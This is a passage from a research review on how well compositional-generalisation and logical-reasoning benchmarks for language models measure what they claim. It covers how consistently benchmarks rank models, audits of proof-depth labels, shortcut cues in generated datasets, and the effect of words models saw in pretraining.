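Program length had almost no predictive power. This is consistent with the large effect of length that Wu and colleagues found on COGS, because neither the grammar nor the template splits in this study were designed to put the longest programs in the test set. Similarity between symbols mattered mainly on COVR, where removing it lowered the AUC for two-node structures from 93.3 to 85.1. A grammar split often leaves structures similar to the held-out one in the training set, such as "and" with "exists" when "or" with "exists"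 is held out.

The position of the errors also supports the rule. In one COVR item, the correct program had "exists" under "or", a pair missing from training. All four models wrote the program correctly up to "exists", then produced a wrong symbol in its place. When models got a COVR program with an unseen pair wrong, their first error was on the second member of such a pair in 76.5% of cases. On the other datasets the figure was only 28% to 45%, and the researchers don't give the rate expected by chance.

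These results don't establish that the missing structure causes the error. A program with an unusual structure may also come from an oddly worded question, and the rule doesn't use the question. The weaker prediction for the reworded Overnight questions suggests wording matters, since people's phrasing adds ambiguity that doesn't appear in the program. When Bogin and colleagues replaced the part of the model that writes the program with an older recurrent network, the best AUC stayed between 72.8 and 85.8 on most of the data but dropped to 60.9 on Schema2QA.

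They also averaged the easiness of the items in each split and compared this average with compound divergence, Google's measure of how much the combinations in training and testing differ. For COVR, average easiness correlated at up to 0.79 with the models' accuracy, compared with 0.36 for low divergence. For the generated Overnight questions, the figures were 0.91 and 0.60. Part of the advantage could come from how they calculated divergence. They used an exponent of 0.5 for compounds, whereas Google's 0.1 puts more weight on whether a compound occurs in training at all. The easiness rule also depends on presence in training, so Google's version of divergence might have correlated better with accuracy.

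### Holding out a structure and its relatives

If the rule is right, a split should be hard when the training set contains neither a particular structure nor anything similar to it. Bogin and colleagues built such splits by choosing one local structure at a time and moving every program that contained it, or a similar enough structure, to the test set. When the structures were parent-child pairs, average accuracy was 19.7% on COVR and 8.4% on Overnight, compared with 94.6% and 54.2% on template splits of the same data.

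They then held out only a random half of each group of similar structures and left the rest in training. Accuracy was 92.6% on COVR and 38.6% on Overnight. On COVR, a model could therefore look almost perfect or mostly incapable depending on whether training included structures similar to those held out.

This is better evidence about cause than the AUC scores, because the researchers chose what to remove. But the test items changed along with the training items, so some of the difference may come from the programs being harder in other ways. The researchers also discarded splits that the rule rated as too easy, keeping only four for COVR and 11 of 44 for Overnight, so the low averages apply only to a selected group of hard splits.

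In another experiment they kept the test set fixed and changed only the training examples. They repeatedly added an example containing a local structure not yet in the training set, and compared this with adding the same number of examples at random. Their method matched or beat random choice on almost every dataset and training size. A set chosen this way is probably more varied in other respects too, but the result fits the finding by Moisio and colleagues that more varied training data makes a fixed test easier. *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization* (2022) applies the same idea to the examples in a prompt. The correct program is unknown when these examples are chosen, so a second model predicts its likely local structures and an algorithm selects examples that cover them.

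### Benchmarks that rank models differently

If two benchmarks measure the same skill, they should mostly agree on which models are better at it. *BenchBrowser* (2026) calls this convergent validity and says people often assume it without testing it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of papers that introduce or use benchmarks for language models, found that 160 papers compared their results with those on similar benchmarks and 294 did not.

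*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) studied compositional generalisation by scoring six modelling approaches on 18 splits of four datasets. The approaches were T5, BART, a Transformer and two recurrent networks trained from scratch, and a network with a built-in parser. The SCAN and COGS datasets are synthetic, while GeoQuery and Spider contain questions written by people. Spider's questions cover many different databases. Four of the splits were random.

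The choice of benchmark can greatly affect how the two pretrained models compare. T5 scored 82.9% and BART 78.6% on the COGS generalisation test, but on SCAN's "jump" split T5 scored 95.0% and BART 0.4%. A researcher who used only COGS would conclude that the two are about equally good at composition.

Sun and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of models and checks whether two splits put them in the same order:

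τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

The average τ between two splits was 0.22. Ignoring ties, two splits put a pair of models in the same order about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some disagreement is unavoidable because scores vary between training runs. When the researchers compared a split with itself across runs, τ averaged 0.76. Because of this variation, they lowered their threshold for high agreement from 0.8, which they had taken from earlier work, to 0.7. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7.

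Even those ten pairs are weak evidence that the splits measure composition. Five include a random split. GeoQuery's random split, for instance, ranked models much as Spider's template split did (τ = 0.84), which suggests both rankings partly reflect general skill at writing database queries. The highest agreement, 0.88, was between two splits of Spider, and *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) warns that tests built from the same source materials are not independent evidence for a claim.

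Some of the low agreement may be noise. On SCAN's template split, five of the six approaches scored between 0% and 1.1%, so their order means little. Across all the splits, however, Sun and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.026) between agreement and average accuracy, so very hard or very easy splits are unlikely to explain the overall result.

Rankings agreed slightly more between different splits of one dataset (average τ of 0.38) than between the same kind of split on different datasets (0.32). The gap is small, and with only four datasets, adding a fifth could easily change it. It is clearer that splitting datasets the same way does little to ensure similar rankings. All four datasets have length splits, and the average τ between those splits was 0.16.

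Splits with the same name may also differ in what they hold out. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) points out that earlier template splits of database queries, including the one for Spider, replaced only values with placeholders. Two queries that differed only in table and column names therefore counted as different templates, and one could be in the training set while the other was in the test set.

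Human-written datasets agreed with each other more (0.54) than synthetic ones did (0.22). But eight of the ten synthetic splits come from SCAN, whose task also differs from those of the other three datasets, so the comparison can't separate the effect of synthetic data from that of SCAN. Even a small change to SCAN can alter the ranking. In the reversed version by Bastings and colleagues, where the model recovers the command from the actions, BART scored 67.6% on the "jump" split, compared with 0.4% in the original.

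Researchers have since applied the same kind of check to other subjects. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks across 53 models and found, for example, that accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, fitted better with reasoning tests than with other bias tests.

### Replacing the words

Pretrained models have an advantage that a split can't remove, because they learned the words during pretraining. Sun and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing words in COGS, GeoQuery and one SCAN split with meaningless strings of similar length. In one version the strings alternated consonants and vowels, and in the other they were random letters. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky had run the same test on COGS in 2022.

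| Model and test | Original words | Consonant-vowel strings | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, COGS generalisation | 82.9% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| BART, COGS generalisation | 78.6% | 44.5% | 33.5% |
| Transformer from scratch, COGS generalisation | 56.1% | 57.6% | 56.6% |
| T5, SCAN "turn left" | 70.3% | 20.0% | 17.7% |
| Transformer from scratch, SCAN "turn left" | 64.8% | 60.4% | 61.9% |
| T5, GeoQuery divergence split | 54.1% | 43.3% | 43.1% |

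The pretrained models lost much of their accuracy, while that of the Transformer trained from scratch barely changed. On SCAN's "turn left" split, T5 fell from first to fifth among the six approaches. T5 still scored at least 99.7% on the ordinary COGS test in every version, so it could learn the strings when it had plenty of examples.

The original scores therefore partly reflect what the models knew about the words before fine-tuning. But the lower scores may underestimate the models' ability to compose. Many COGS test words have only one training example, and a pretrained model may need more examples to learn how to use an odd string of letters, even if it would combine the new word correctly afterwards.

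Sun and colleagues suggest that controlling for familiar words makes benchmarks more consistent, but their evidence is slight. After they replaced those words, the average τ between altered and unaltered splits rose only from 0.25 to 0.26. Among the altered splits it fell from 0.49 to 0.41, although it rose slightly without SCAN.

### Later models

No one appears to have directly replicated either study with models from 2025 or 2026. Both studies fine-tuned T5 and BART, which date from around 2020, on each split. People mostly prompt current language models without training them on the benchmark, so it is much less clear which structures count as unseen.

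The closest later work on overlap, *Do LLMs Align with My Task?* (Rafiei, Heisler and colleagues, 2025), concerns database queries. It compares sequences of up to 15 symbols in the training and target queries, after removing names and values. It then divides the training queries' similarity to the target queries by the similarity of the model's own attempts before fine-tuning. This ratio correlated with the improvement from fine-tuning at 0.62 for CodeLlama and 0.54 for Qwen2.

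For the newer Qwen2.5-Coder models, the correlation was 0.03. These models already wrote good queries, and fine-tuning changed their accuracy by less than 1%, which left almost no change to predict. We'd expect this result if pretraining had already covered most of the structures. In that case, comparing a test only with the fine-tuning data would miss most of what makes an item familiar. The study compared whole datasets rather than holding out particular combinations, so it doesn't directly test the rule by Bogin and colleagues.

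*CompoST* (Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano, 2025) did control which combinations appeared in training. Its questions involve chains and branches of facts, such as who is married to Marian Shields Robinson's child and is also Malia Obama's parent. Training always included every basic fact needed, along with examples of how to chain and join facts. It also included pieces of the full pattern, with up to 75% of the links in the easy version, 50% in the medium version and 25% in the hard version.

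The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, and used F1 to score the answers its queries returned. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and extra answers. The model scored 0.45 on the easy version, 0.26 on the medium one and 0.09 on the hard one. The questions left over from training are split by size, and the larger half form the test set. A lower limit leaves smaller questions in that set, so larger test questions don't explain the drop. But a lower limit also means fewer training questions, so these scores don't separate the effect of missing large pieces from the effect of having less data.

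When Schmidt and colleagues put the relevant smaller questions and their queries into the prompt, the best scores were 0.57, 0.55 and 0.51. Most of the difference between the versions disappeared, although the models still failed often. The large drop after fine-tuning therefore reflects, at least partly, how well the model could recall the pieces, as well as how well it could combine them. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) likewise notes that prompts telling a model to break a problem into parts have produced high scores on CFQ and COGS, where earlier models failed.

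*GLARE* (2026) describes a system that turns questions into database queries, and its results show that an average score can combine two kinds of novelty. The fine-tuned model got 19.5% of 118 test items with query constructs absent from training exactly right. It got every item right in two categories that rearranged familiar fragments, such as a chain of filters, and none right in five that mostly called for new syntax, such as ranking rows within a group. The rule by Bogin and colleagues doesn't cover new syntax, because their splits require every symbol in the test to appear in training.

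## Audits of what test problems require

A researcher can find out what is new in a database query by comparing it with the training queries. Logic problems are harder to inspect because the text gives the premises and the goal but not the reasoning that connects them. Proof-depth splits therefore rely on a label that records the length of one proof. Juran and colleagues audited eight datasets to find out how much of the recorded proof a solver needs.

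### One problem with 42 proofs

A distractor made the label wrong in the earlier example, which had the premises a, a→b, b→c, c→d, d→e and e→f and the goal f. Juran and colleagues use the same chain to show that the label can mislead even without a distractor.

The planned proof applies modus ponens, which derives b from a and a→b, five times. Suppose the solver may also chain two implications, so that a→b and b→c give a→c. If the only premises are a, a→b and b→c, the solver can prove c in two ways. It can derive b and then c, or it can derive a→c and apply that to a. Both proofs take two steps and use all three premises, but they share no steps.

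The full chain has 42 minimal proofs, meaning proofs from which no step can be dropped. Each combines neighbouring items in the row of six premises until only f is left, and there is one proof for each way of bracketing the row. All 42 take five steps and use every premise, but no step occurs in all of them.

A stated depth of five can therefore hide several different counts:

- The shallowest proof is the one with the fewest levels, where steps that don't depend on each other can share a level.
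- The smallest proof is the one with the fewest rule applications.
- The mandatory steps are the rule applications that occur in every proof.

For this chain, the smallest proof has five steps and the shallowest has three levels. On the first level of the shallowest proof, the solver derives b, chains b→c with c→d, and chains d→e with e→f. On the second level it derives d, and on the third it derives f. No step is mandatory. If the solver may use only modus ponens, the smallest proof has five steps, the shallowest has five levels, and five steps are mandatory.

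So each count depends on the rules a solver may use. In the extreme case, a rule that allowed any valid conclusion from any premises would reduce every proof to one step. Juran and colleagues prove that adding rules may make a mandatory step optional but never makes an optional step mandatory, because new rules can create new proofs but can't remove old ones. When they merged some pairs of steps into single rules, the average number of mandatory steps fell from 11.1 to 8.7, but problems that had more mandatory steps than others before the merge mostly still had more after it.

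To count mandatory steps, their program takes any one proof and removes its steps one at a time. After each removal, it carries out all the remaining rule applications until nothing new follows. If the goal has not been derived, the removed step was mandatory. The program doesn't need to check steps outside the chosen proof, because that proof reaches the goal without them.

A problem with no mandatory steps may still require a long proof. For example, it could have two separate ten-step proofs, and a solver would have to complete one of them. It could also be trivial because the goal is already among the premises.

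### ProofWriter

*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) provides several sets of 100,000 questions about short lists of facts and rules in simple English. In one example, Charlie is blue and big, blue people are kind, kind people are young, and people who are big and young are quiet. Proving that Charlie is quiet takes three steps. The easiest set contains only questions that need no inference, and the hardest includes questions that need up to five steps.

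Some of the depth-5 questions have more than 3,000 possible proofs, but these proofs can differ in their details and still share their main steps. In a sample of 300 depth-5 questions, Juran and colleagues found an average of 4.74 mandatory steps, and the smallest proof averaged 5.05 steps.

ProofWriter's depth is real, but its questions vary little in other ways. The depth-5 questions contain only 42 distinct combinations of mandatory rule kinds, counting how often each kind occurs but ignoring order. Between 85% and 90% of the facts in a problem are not used in any answer. Many new depth-5 questions may therefore need the same kinds of steps.

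A depth cut-off on ProofWriter changes the task, as Tafjord and colleagues' results show. They trained a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters on questions up to depth 3. On depth-5 questions, it gave the right answer 72.9% of the time but a fully correct proof only 27.4% of the time. After training on questions up to depth 5, the figures were 99.9% and 89.3%. Scoring only the answers would have greatly overstated how well the model trained up to depth 3 handled long proofs.

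Another version learned to make one inference at a time, repeating until nothing new followed. Trained on problems from the sets up to depth 3, it got 98.9% of the depth-5 answers and 87.8% of the proofs right. However, the depth limit applied only to the questions. The facts and rules in some depth-3 problems lead to conclusions up to seven steps deep, although no question covers them. Since this version learned to derive every conclusion, it may have practised some inferences beyond the limit.

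### FLD×2

*Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2024) introduced FLD×2, a corpus for training language models. Its generator samples a proof of one to eight steps in logical symbols, adds up to 20 distractors and turns everything into English with randomly chosen words. Many distractors closely resemble a premise. If a premise is "F implies H", a distractor might be "F and G together imply H", which is useless without G.

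The generator uses about 50 rules. Some of them, such as the chaining of implications, combine several basic steps. Morishita and colleagues included these larger rules because models struggled to build long proofs from basic steps. The larger rules make the training data more varied, but they can also make individual basic steps optional, because a model can use a larger rule instead.

Juran and colleagues measured FLD×2 problems at each stated depth. In FLD×2, applying a general statement to an individual counts as a step, such as going from "everything blue is kind" to "if Charlie is blue, he is kind". It doesn't count as a step under Juran and colleagues' rules, so the second column gives the stated depth without such steps.

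| Stated depth | Without steps to individuals | Shallowest proof | Smallest proof | Mandatory steps | Minimal proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 1.97 | 1.93 | 1.93 | 1.01 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 2.56 | 2.14 | 2.56 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| 4 | 3.29 | 2.38 | 3.17 | 1.71 | 2.62 |
| 5 | 4.35 | 2.38 | 3.08 | 2.08 | 3.56 |

Up to depth 4, the smallest proof is about as long as the adjusted label indicates. At depth 5, about half of the problems have a shorter proof than the recorded one. The number of mandatory steps grows much more slowly with depth, and a depth-5 problem has only about two. Across all depths, 40% of problems have no mandatory steps, either because the goal is already a premise or because the solver can combine the same premises in different orders.

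A split could train a model on FLD×2 problems up to depth 4 and test it on depth 5. Compared with the deepest training problems, the test problems have a higher depth label and 0.37 more mandatory steps on average, but their shallowest and smallest proofs are no deeper or larger. Because the cut-off changes the label more than the task, a good score would be weak evidence that the model can build longer proofs than it saw in training.

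A cut-off between depths 2 and 3 would be more meaningful, because the smallest proof grows from 1.93 to 2.56 steps. However, the number of mandatory steps still rises by only 0.19. The model has to do somewhat more work, but it rarely has to follow one particular new sequence of steps.

The depth-5 figures, including the average of 2.08, cover only 65% of the problems at that depth. Juran and colleagues' rules could not derive the rest, for example because the proof starts from a temporary assumption, and these problems may well require more steps. The depth-4 row is also uncertain because it rests on only 24 problems.

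The choice of rules is a smaller concern. Juran and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they used FLD×2's basic rules and three of its larger ones. When they also allowed a solver to turn "a implies b" into "not b implies not a", the depth-5 average fell from 2.08 to 1.37.

### ProverQA

In *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025) built the 1,500 problems of ProverQA backwards from their conclusions, as the generators described earlier do. A theorem prover works out which statements must be true along the way, and a language model rewrites the result as a story. Easy problems have one or two steps, medium ones three to five, and hard ones six to nine.

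The theorem prover ensures that the recorded reasoning is valid, but not that every step is necessary. For instance, a recorded proof might include the inference that Mara is fit because she trains, followed by a rule that anyone who trains or is fit may compete. The rule already applies to Mara because she trains, so the inference about her fitness is unnecessary.

Juran and colleagues checked whether a smaller set of premises than the one in the recorded proof would give the same conclusion. A smaller set was enough in 8% of easy problems, 30% of medium ones and 54% of hard ones. The result doesn't depend on the choice of proof rules, because it depends only on which premises logically imply the conclusion. But the check doesn't measure how many steps a solver can save, so a hard problem with one unnecessary premise may still need a long proof.

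The models that Qi and colleagues tested barely exceeded 50% on the hard problems, even when they wrote out their reasoning. Those models are now old. Their low scores also don't show that long proofs were the cause, because the hard problems require reasoning in more varied directions and ProverQA includes distractors that are logically related to the proof but don't help determine the answer.

### Boxes

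A dataset that tests memory for changing situations can also require fewer steps than it seems to. In the Boxes dataset (Kim and Schuster, 2023), a text describes the contents of seven boxes and then lists operations that add, remove or move objects. The model must then state the final contents of one or more boxes. If no operation affects a box, the model can answer by copying the initial description, so *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) reports accuracy by the number of operations that affect the box in question.

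Juran and colleagues found that this precaution is not enough for the base version of the data. In that version, the last sentence that names an object always determines where that object is. Suppose the peach starts in Box 1 and the apple in Box 0, and the text then puts a watch into Box 1 and moves the apple there. The last mention of each object places it in Box 1, so a reader can give the right answer without working out what the box contained earlier.

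Counting the operations on a box also overstates how many matter, because later operations can undo earlier ones. In 94% of cases with five or more operations, the answer depended on fewer of them.

A harder version moves the contents of a box without naming them, so a reader has to know what was in the box at the time. The last-mention rule gets 82% of these problems right when there is one operation and 54% when there are five or more. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) uses only unnamed moves in its advanced version and puts objects in only half of the boxes, so that each object goes through more operations.

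There is also evidence that models solve Boxes problems without following each change. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, trained simple classifiers to read the locations of objects from the internal activity of CodeLlama-13B. Just before the model answered, the classifiers could tell with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object was in the queried box. When they had to identify the contents of all the boxes, their accuracy on the objects in the text stayed below 30%. The model seemed to collect the relevant mentions in parallel once it reached the question, and the researchers found no sign that it worked through successive states of the queried box from one layer to the next.

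Tang and colleagues suspect that naming each object in the operations encourages this method. They also found that the model handles removal with a general signal that suppresses the removed object, which let them correctly predict some of its errors. Their models answered directly, so a model that writes out each change may work differently. But a score on the base version can't distinguish the two methods when both give the right answer.

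### Puzzles and plans

ZebraLogic consists of grid puzzles in which a solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. Juran and colleagues found that solving a puzzle fully requires all of its clues. But for 71% of the cells that their program could fill in, no step was mandatory, usually because several routes led from the same clues to the same answer. A model can therefore get a cell right without using most of the interactions in the puzzle.

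The audit found the opposite for plans that rearrange stacks of blocks. In the Blocksworld problems from the PlanBench collection, 84% of the actions in the shortest plan occur in every successful plan. Mystery Blocksworld replaces the ordinary words with unrelated ones but keeps the structure, and the audit confirmed that the required actions are identical. Yet older models had scored as high as 62.6% on the original and less than 5% on this variant, so two problems that require the same steps can still differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

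The two remaining datasets allowed only a check on premises. In a corrected version of FOLIO, a set of human-written logic problems, each problem has 6.6 premises on average, and an answer needs 4.1 of them. 93% of the problems have only one minimal set of premises. In LogicGraph, which is meant to have several proofs per problem, none of the large problems has a premise that every proof needs.

### Building problems without a way around

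A dataset designer could generate problems in the usual way and keep only those that require every planned step. This works for short proofs but becomes wasteful for long ones. Juran and colleagues found that among generated problems with 30 planned steps, only 5% in one simple logic and 15% in another required all 30. Removing distractors can't fix the rest, because the shortcut may lie inside the planned proof.

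Their method builds the proof backwards, using a catalogue of small proof patterns that a solver can bypass. In one such pattern, the result of one use of modus ponens becomes the starting fact for another, as in the chain from a to f. A solver can bypass this pattern by chaining the implications. Whenever the next step would complete a pattern in the catalogue, the program chooses a different step.

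In one of the resulting problems, the goal is to prove that Kenji is calm. The premises are, in slightly different words:

- Nora is happy or Kenji is calm.
- Jonas studies law.
- If Tara drinks tea, Grace is busy.
- Grace isn't busy.
- If Jonas studies law, then Nora is unhappy and Bob is tired unless Tara drinks tea.

Grace isn't busy, so Tara doesn't drink tea. Jonas studies law, so unless Tara drinks tea, Nora is unhappy and Bob is tired. Tara doesn't drink tea, so both are true. The fourth step keeps only the part about Nora, and the fifth concludes that Kenji is calm. Under the stated rules, this is the only minimal proof, and all five steps are required.

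After building a problem, the program checks all of it, including the distractors. If it finds a new shortcut, it adds the pattern to the catalogue and tries again. Each finished problem comes with a certificate listing the proof and its mandatory steps, which a separate program verifies. With the catalogue, the method succeeded in 99% to 100% of requests for proofs of 20 to 60 steps in the two logics.

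The certificates apply to the logic, not the English wording. If a solver is allowed to chain implications, the method excludes any problem that contains a plain chain like the one from a to f, even though such chains are an ordinary form of composition. A certified test is therefore not a representative sample of problems with long proofs.

### When required steps predict errors

Juran and colleagues then tested whether required steps predict where current models fail. They used about 400 certified problems in which the premises prove or refute a hypothesis, and another group in which the premises do neither. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B are recent open models, and gpt-oss-120b is an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. "Low" and "high" refer to how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

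| Mandatory steps | 1–3 | 4–7 | 8–12 | 13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (low) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| gpt-oss-120b (high) | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b (low) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b falls sharply as the number of mandatory steps rises, and more reasoning hardly helps. It usually answers that the premises don't settle the question. In every error that the researchers traced by hand, the model reported that a premise was missing when it was in the text. The larger number of premises in longer problems doesn't explain the whole decline. Among problems with fewer than 15 premises, accuracy was 58% with up to seven mandatory steps and 17% with 13 or more.

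DeepSeek-V4-Flash made no errors on the same problems, so they are solvable as written, and at least one current model can solve problems with 13 or more mandatory steps. Certified depth can therefore separate some models, but this test is too easy to find the limits of others.

On FLD×2, errors also became more common as the stated depth rose, partly because of the wording. Deeper problems more often include general statements, which FLD×2 usually phrases with words like "something" or "somebody". The models often read these statements as being about one particular thing. At the same stated depth, a general statement in the proof lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy by 20 to 40 percentage points.

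To test this explanation, Juran and colleagues changed only the quantifier, for example from "something" to "everything". Accuracy rose from 59% to 66% for gpt-oss-120b and from 58% to 63% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both gains are close to what chance could produce and much smaller than the gap between problems with and without general statements, so the wording is probably only one of the causes.

Optional steps didn't make FLD×2 problems easier. Among problems with the same stated depth and proof size, gpt-oss-120b did better when more of the smallest proof was mandatory, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed no clear difference. Optional steps are a reason to doubt that a test requires the reasoning it is meant to test, but they aren't evidence that a model found an easier way to solve the problems.

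### Training on mandatory steps

If stated depth often exceeds required depth, training data with more mandatory steps might teach a model more. Juran and colleagues tested this with the pretrained model Qwen3-0.6B. They made two training sets of 3,000 examples, and the recorded proofs in both averaged 5.8 steps. One set averaged 2.5 mandatory steps and the other averaged 5.8. They trained the model to predict only whether the premises proved the hypothesis, refuted it or did neither.

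At first, more mandatory steps seemed to help, as the model became 11 percentage points better at distinguishing proof from refutation on one test. But in the set with more mandatory steps, negation was also 34 percentage points more common in refuted hypotheses than in proved ones, compared with 13 points in the other set. A model could therefore use "not" as a cue for the answer. This cue helped on tests with the same pattern but hurt on tests where it was misleading.

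The researchers then rebuilt both sets so that half of the hypotheses with each label and stated depth contained a negation. Across 14 training runs per set, they found no detectable difference in this ability on any of eight tests. The largest remaining gain was 5 percentage points, with an interval from about zero to 10. But the model trained on more mandatory steps answered "neither" more often on three tests, including ProverQA, where the share rose from 48% to 58%.

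This result tempers the criticism of datasets like FLD×2, because optional steps don't appear to make examples much worse as training material, at least for a small model that learns only labels. They still make a test harder to interpret. The number of possible proofs also mattered little in training, but training on a mixture of depths mattered more. When Qwen3-0.6B trained only on problems with eight or more mandatory steps, it answered "neither" on about half of the FLD×2 problems that had a proof or refutation.

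Training on certified problems did make a clear difference when the model had to write a proof. Juran and colleagues counted an answer as supported if it was right and the premises cited in the proof were sufficient for it. On new certified problems, a model trained on certified problems gave supported answers 63% of the time, and a model trained on ordinary generated problems did so 30% of the time. On problems with 11 to 15 mandatory steps, the figures were 67% and 12%. This comparison is less controlled, because the test problems came from the same generator as the certified training set. The check also covered only the choice of premises, not the validity of each step.

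### Right answers without a proof

Even if a problem has many steps that every proof must include, a model that only has to answer "true" or "false" can be right without a proof if another feature of the problem reveals the answer.

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, an early pretrained Transformer, on generated problems with facts such as "Alice is happy" and rules such as "if happy and kind, then calm". The model had to decide whether a further statement followed. They labelled the depth of each true statement by its shallowest proof, so the labels were not inflated. They also set BERT's parameters by hand to solve every problem up to depth 10, which showed that the model was large enough for the task.

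They generated the problems with two samplers. The rules-first sampler picked random facts and rules, then computed which statements were true. The labels-first sampler chose which statements would be true, then picked facts and rules to match. Both could produce every problem in the dataset, but with different probabilities. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
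|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Labels-first | Labels-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels-first | Rules-first | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

The rules of logic were the same for both samplers, so a model that had learned them should have done well on both collections. A random split of either collection would have missed BERT's failure to do so and suggested that it had learned to reason. Training on the two collections together did not solve the problem. That model scored 95.6% at depth 6 on new problems from the same mixture, but only 55.2% after a small change to the labels-first sampler.

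One cue was the number of rules. Adding rules can make an unprovable statement provable but never the reverse, so the answer is more often "true" in problems with more rules. In the rules-first collection, the answer was "true" for about half of the problems with 38 rules and for 93% of those with 80. Zhang and colleagues removed this cue for problems with up to 80 rules by selecting a balanced set. BERT's accuracy on labels-first problems of depth 6 then rose from 57.3% to 68.1%, which is good evidence that the cue had caused some of its errors.

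Removing every cue would be much harder. To balance the number of rules alone, the researchers had to generate ten times as many problems as they kept. The number of facts and the average length of the rules also helped predict the answer, and combinations of cues predicted it better. For one combination of three cues, 99.1% of the answers were "true", and balancing it would have required generating at least 55 times as many problems.

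ProofWriter has such a cue even though its depth is real. Juran and colleagues found that the hypothesis contains a negation in 96% of the refuted test items and 7% of the proved ones. A program that answers "refuted" when the hypothesis contains a negation, and "proved" otherwise, gets 94.5% of these items right without using the premises.

Training a model to produce the proof seems to reduce its reliance on cues. *Reasoning in Transformers* (2024) repeated Zhang and colleagues' experiment and again found that BERT did badly when the sampler changed. A model that generated its proof step by step was clearly more accurate across the samplers and depended much less on features such as the number of rules.

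## Exposure during pretraining

A held-out split restricts only the examples in its own training set, not a model's pretraining data. In *COGS*, "hedgehog" appears once in training, as a subject, and the test uses it as an object. A network trained only on COGS has no other evidence about the word. A pretrained model has probably read many sentences about hedgehogs before fine-tuning, including some that use the word as an object.

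Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, compare this to a well-known experiment with children. A child hears about one "wug" and then has to complete "There are two ...". The answer "wugs" is evidence of a plural rule, because no child has heard the word before. If the word were "slug", the child might instead remember having heard "slugs".

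Kim and colleagues respond to the objection that pretraining text contains no logical formulas and so can't reveal the answers to COGS. They say the test is meant to show whether a model that understands "X saw Y" also understands "Y saw X" without direct evidence. Ordinary sentences with "hedgehog" as an object are such evidence, even without a formula. How much they help has to be measured.

### Replacing the reserved words

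Kim and colleagues replaced the 21 words that COGS restricts to certain contexts and left the rest of the dataset unchanged. In one version they used meaningless strings, so "Emma liked the hedgehog" became "Emma liked the bahufowu". Some strings alternated consonants and vowels and others were random letters, with lengths from 7 to 29. They searched C4, the web text used to pretrain T5, to make sure none of the strings occurred there.

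T5 splits a string like "bahufowu" into fragments from its vocabulary, each represented by an embedding, a list of numbers learned in pretraining. In the other version, Kim and colleagues gave each reserved word a new vocabulary entry with its own embedding, so that the word was no longer built from fragments seen in pretraining. They tried three starting points for these embeddings: random numbers, an average of the existing embeddings, and spare entries that T5 had never used.

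They also wrote a control test of 12,000 sentences that use the reserved words in the same roles as in training. If training included "The hedgehog ate the cake", the control test might include "The hedgehog ate the donut". The table gives the accuracy of T5-base in percent. "New word-role pairs" are the COGS test items in which only the pairing of word and structure is new.

| Reserved words | Whole COGS generalisation test | New word-role pairs | Control test, familiar roles |
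|---|---|---|---|
| Original English words | 83.3 | 96.3 | 97.3 |
| Meaningless strings (four kinds) | 64.2 to 69.2 | 74.0 to 79.8 | 69.9 to 78.3 |
| New entries, random start | 32.3 | 36.8 | 79.3 |
| New entries, average start | 6.0 | 7.0 | 37.9 |
| Spare entries | 5.9 | 6.8 | 40.4 |

The overall test score fell by 14 to 19 percentage points with strings and by at least 51 points with new entries. Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier work had substantially overestimated how well pretrained models generalise.

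### Hard words or hard combinations

The control test helps to check whether unfamiliar words are harder to process in any position. With strings, accuracy in familiar roles fell about as far as accuracy in new roles. If T5 had lost only the knowledge that a hedgehog can be an object, it should have kept its score on sentences where the word was still a subject. The experiment therefore shows that the original score depended on familiarity with the words, but it gives no evidence that new combinations caused extra difficulty.

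With new entries, the gap between familiar and new roles was large. In the random-start version, T5 got 79.3% of the familiar roles right but only 36.8% of the new ones. Kim and colleagues rule out that T5 was unable to produce the new entries, since about 97% of its answers to these items contained at least one. They also argue that hard words can't explain the gap, because a model that composes systematically should handle "Mary saw John" after learning "John saw Mary", however it represents the names.

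Their follow-up experiment complicates that conclusion. They repeated the new-entry test with T5-small, a smaller version of the model, after different amounts of pretraining. It scored 74.9% without pretraining and 27.9% after the full pretraining on a trillion tokens (words or word fragments). After 1 million to 1 billion tokens of Wikipedia, scores ranged from 52% to 79% with no steady decline. The gap between familiar and new roles stayed below 9 points in these models but was 48 points in the fully pretrained one.

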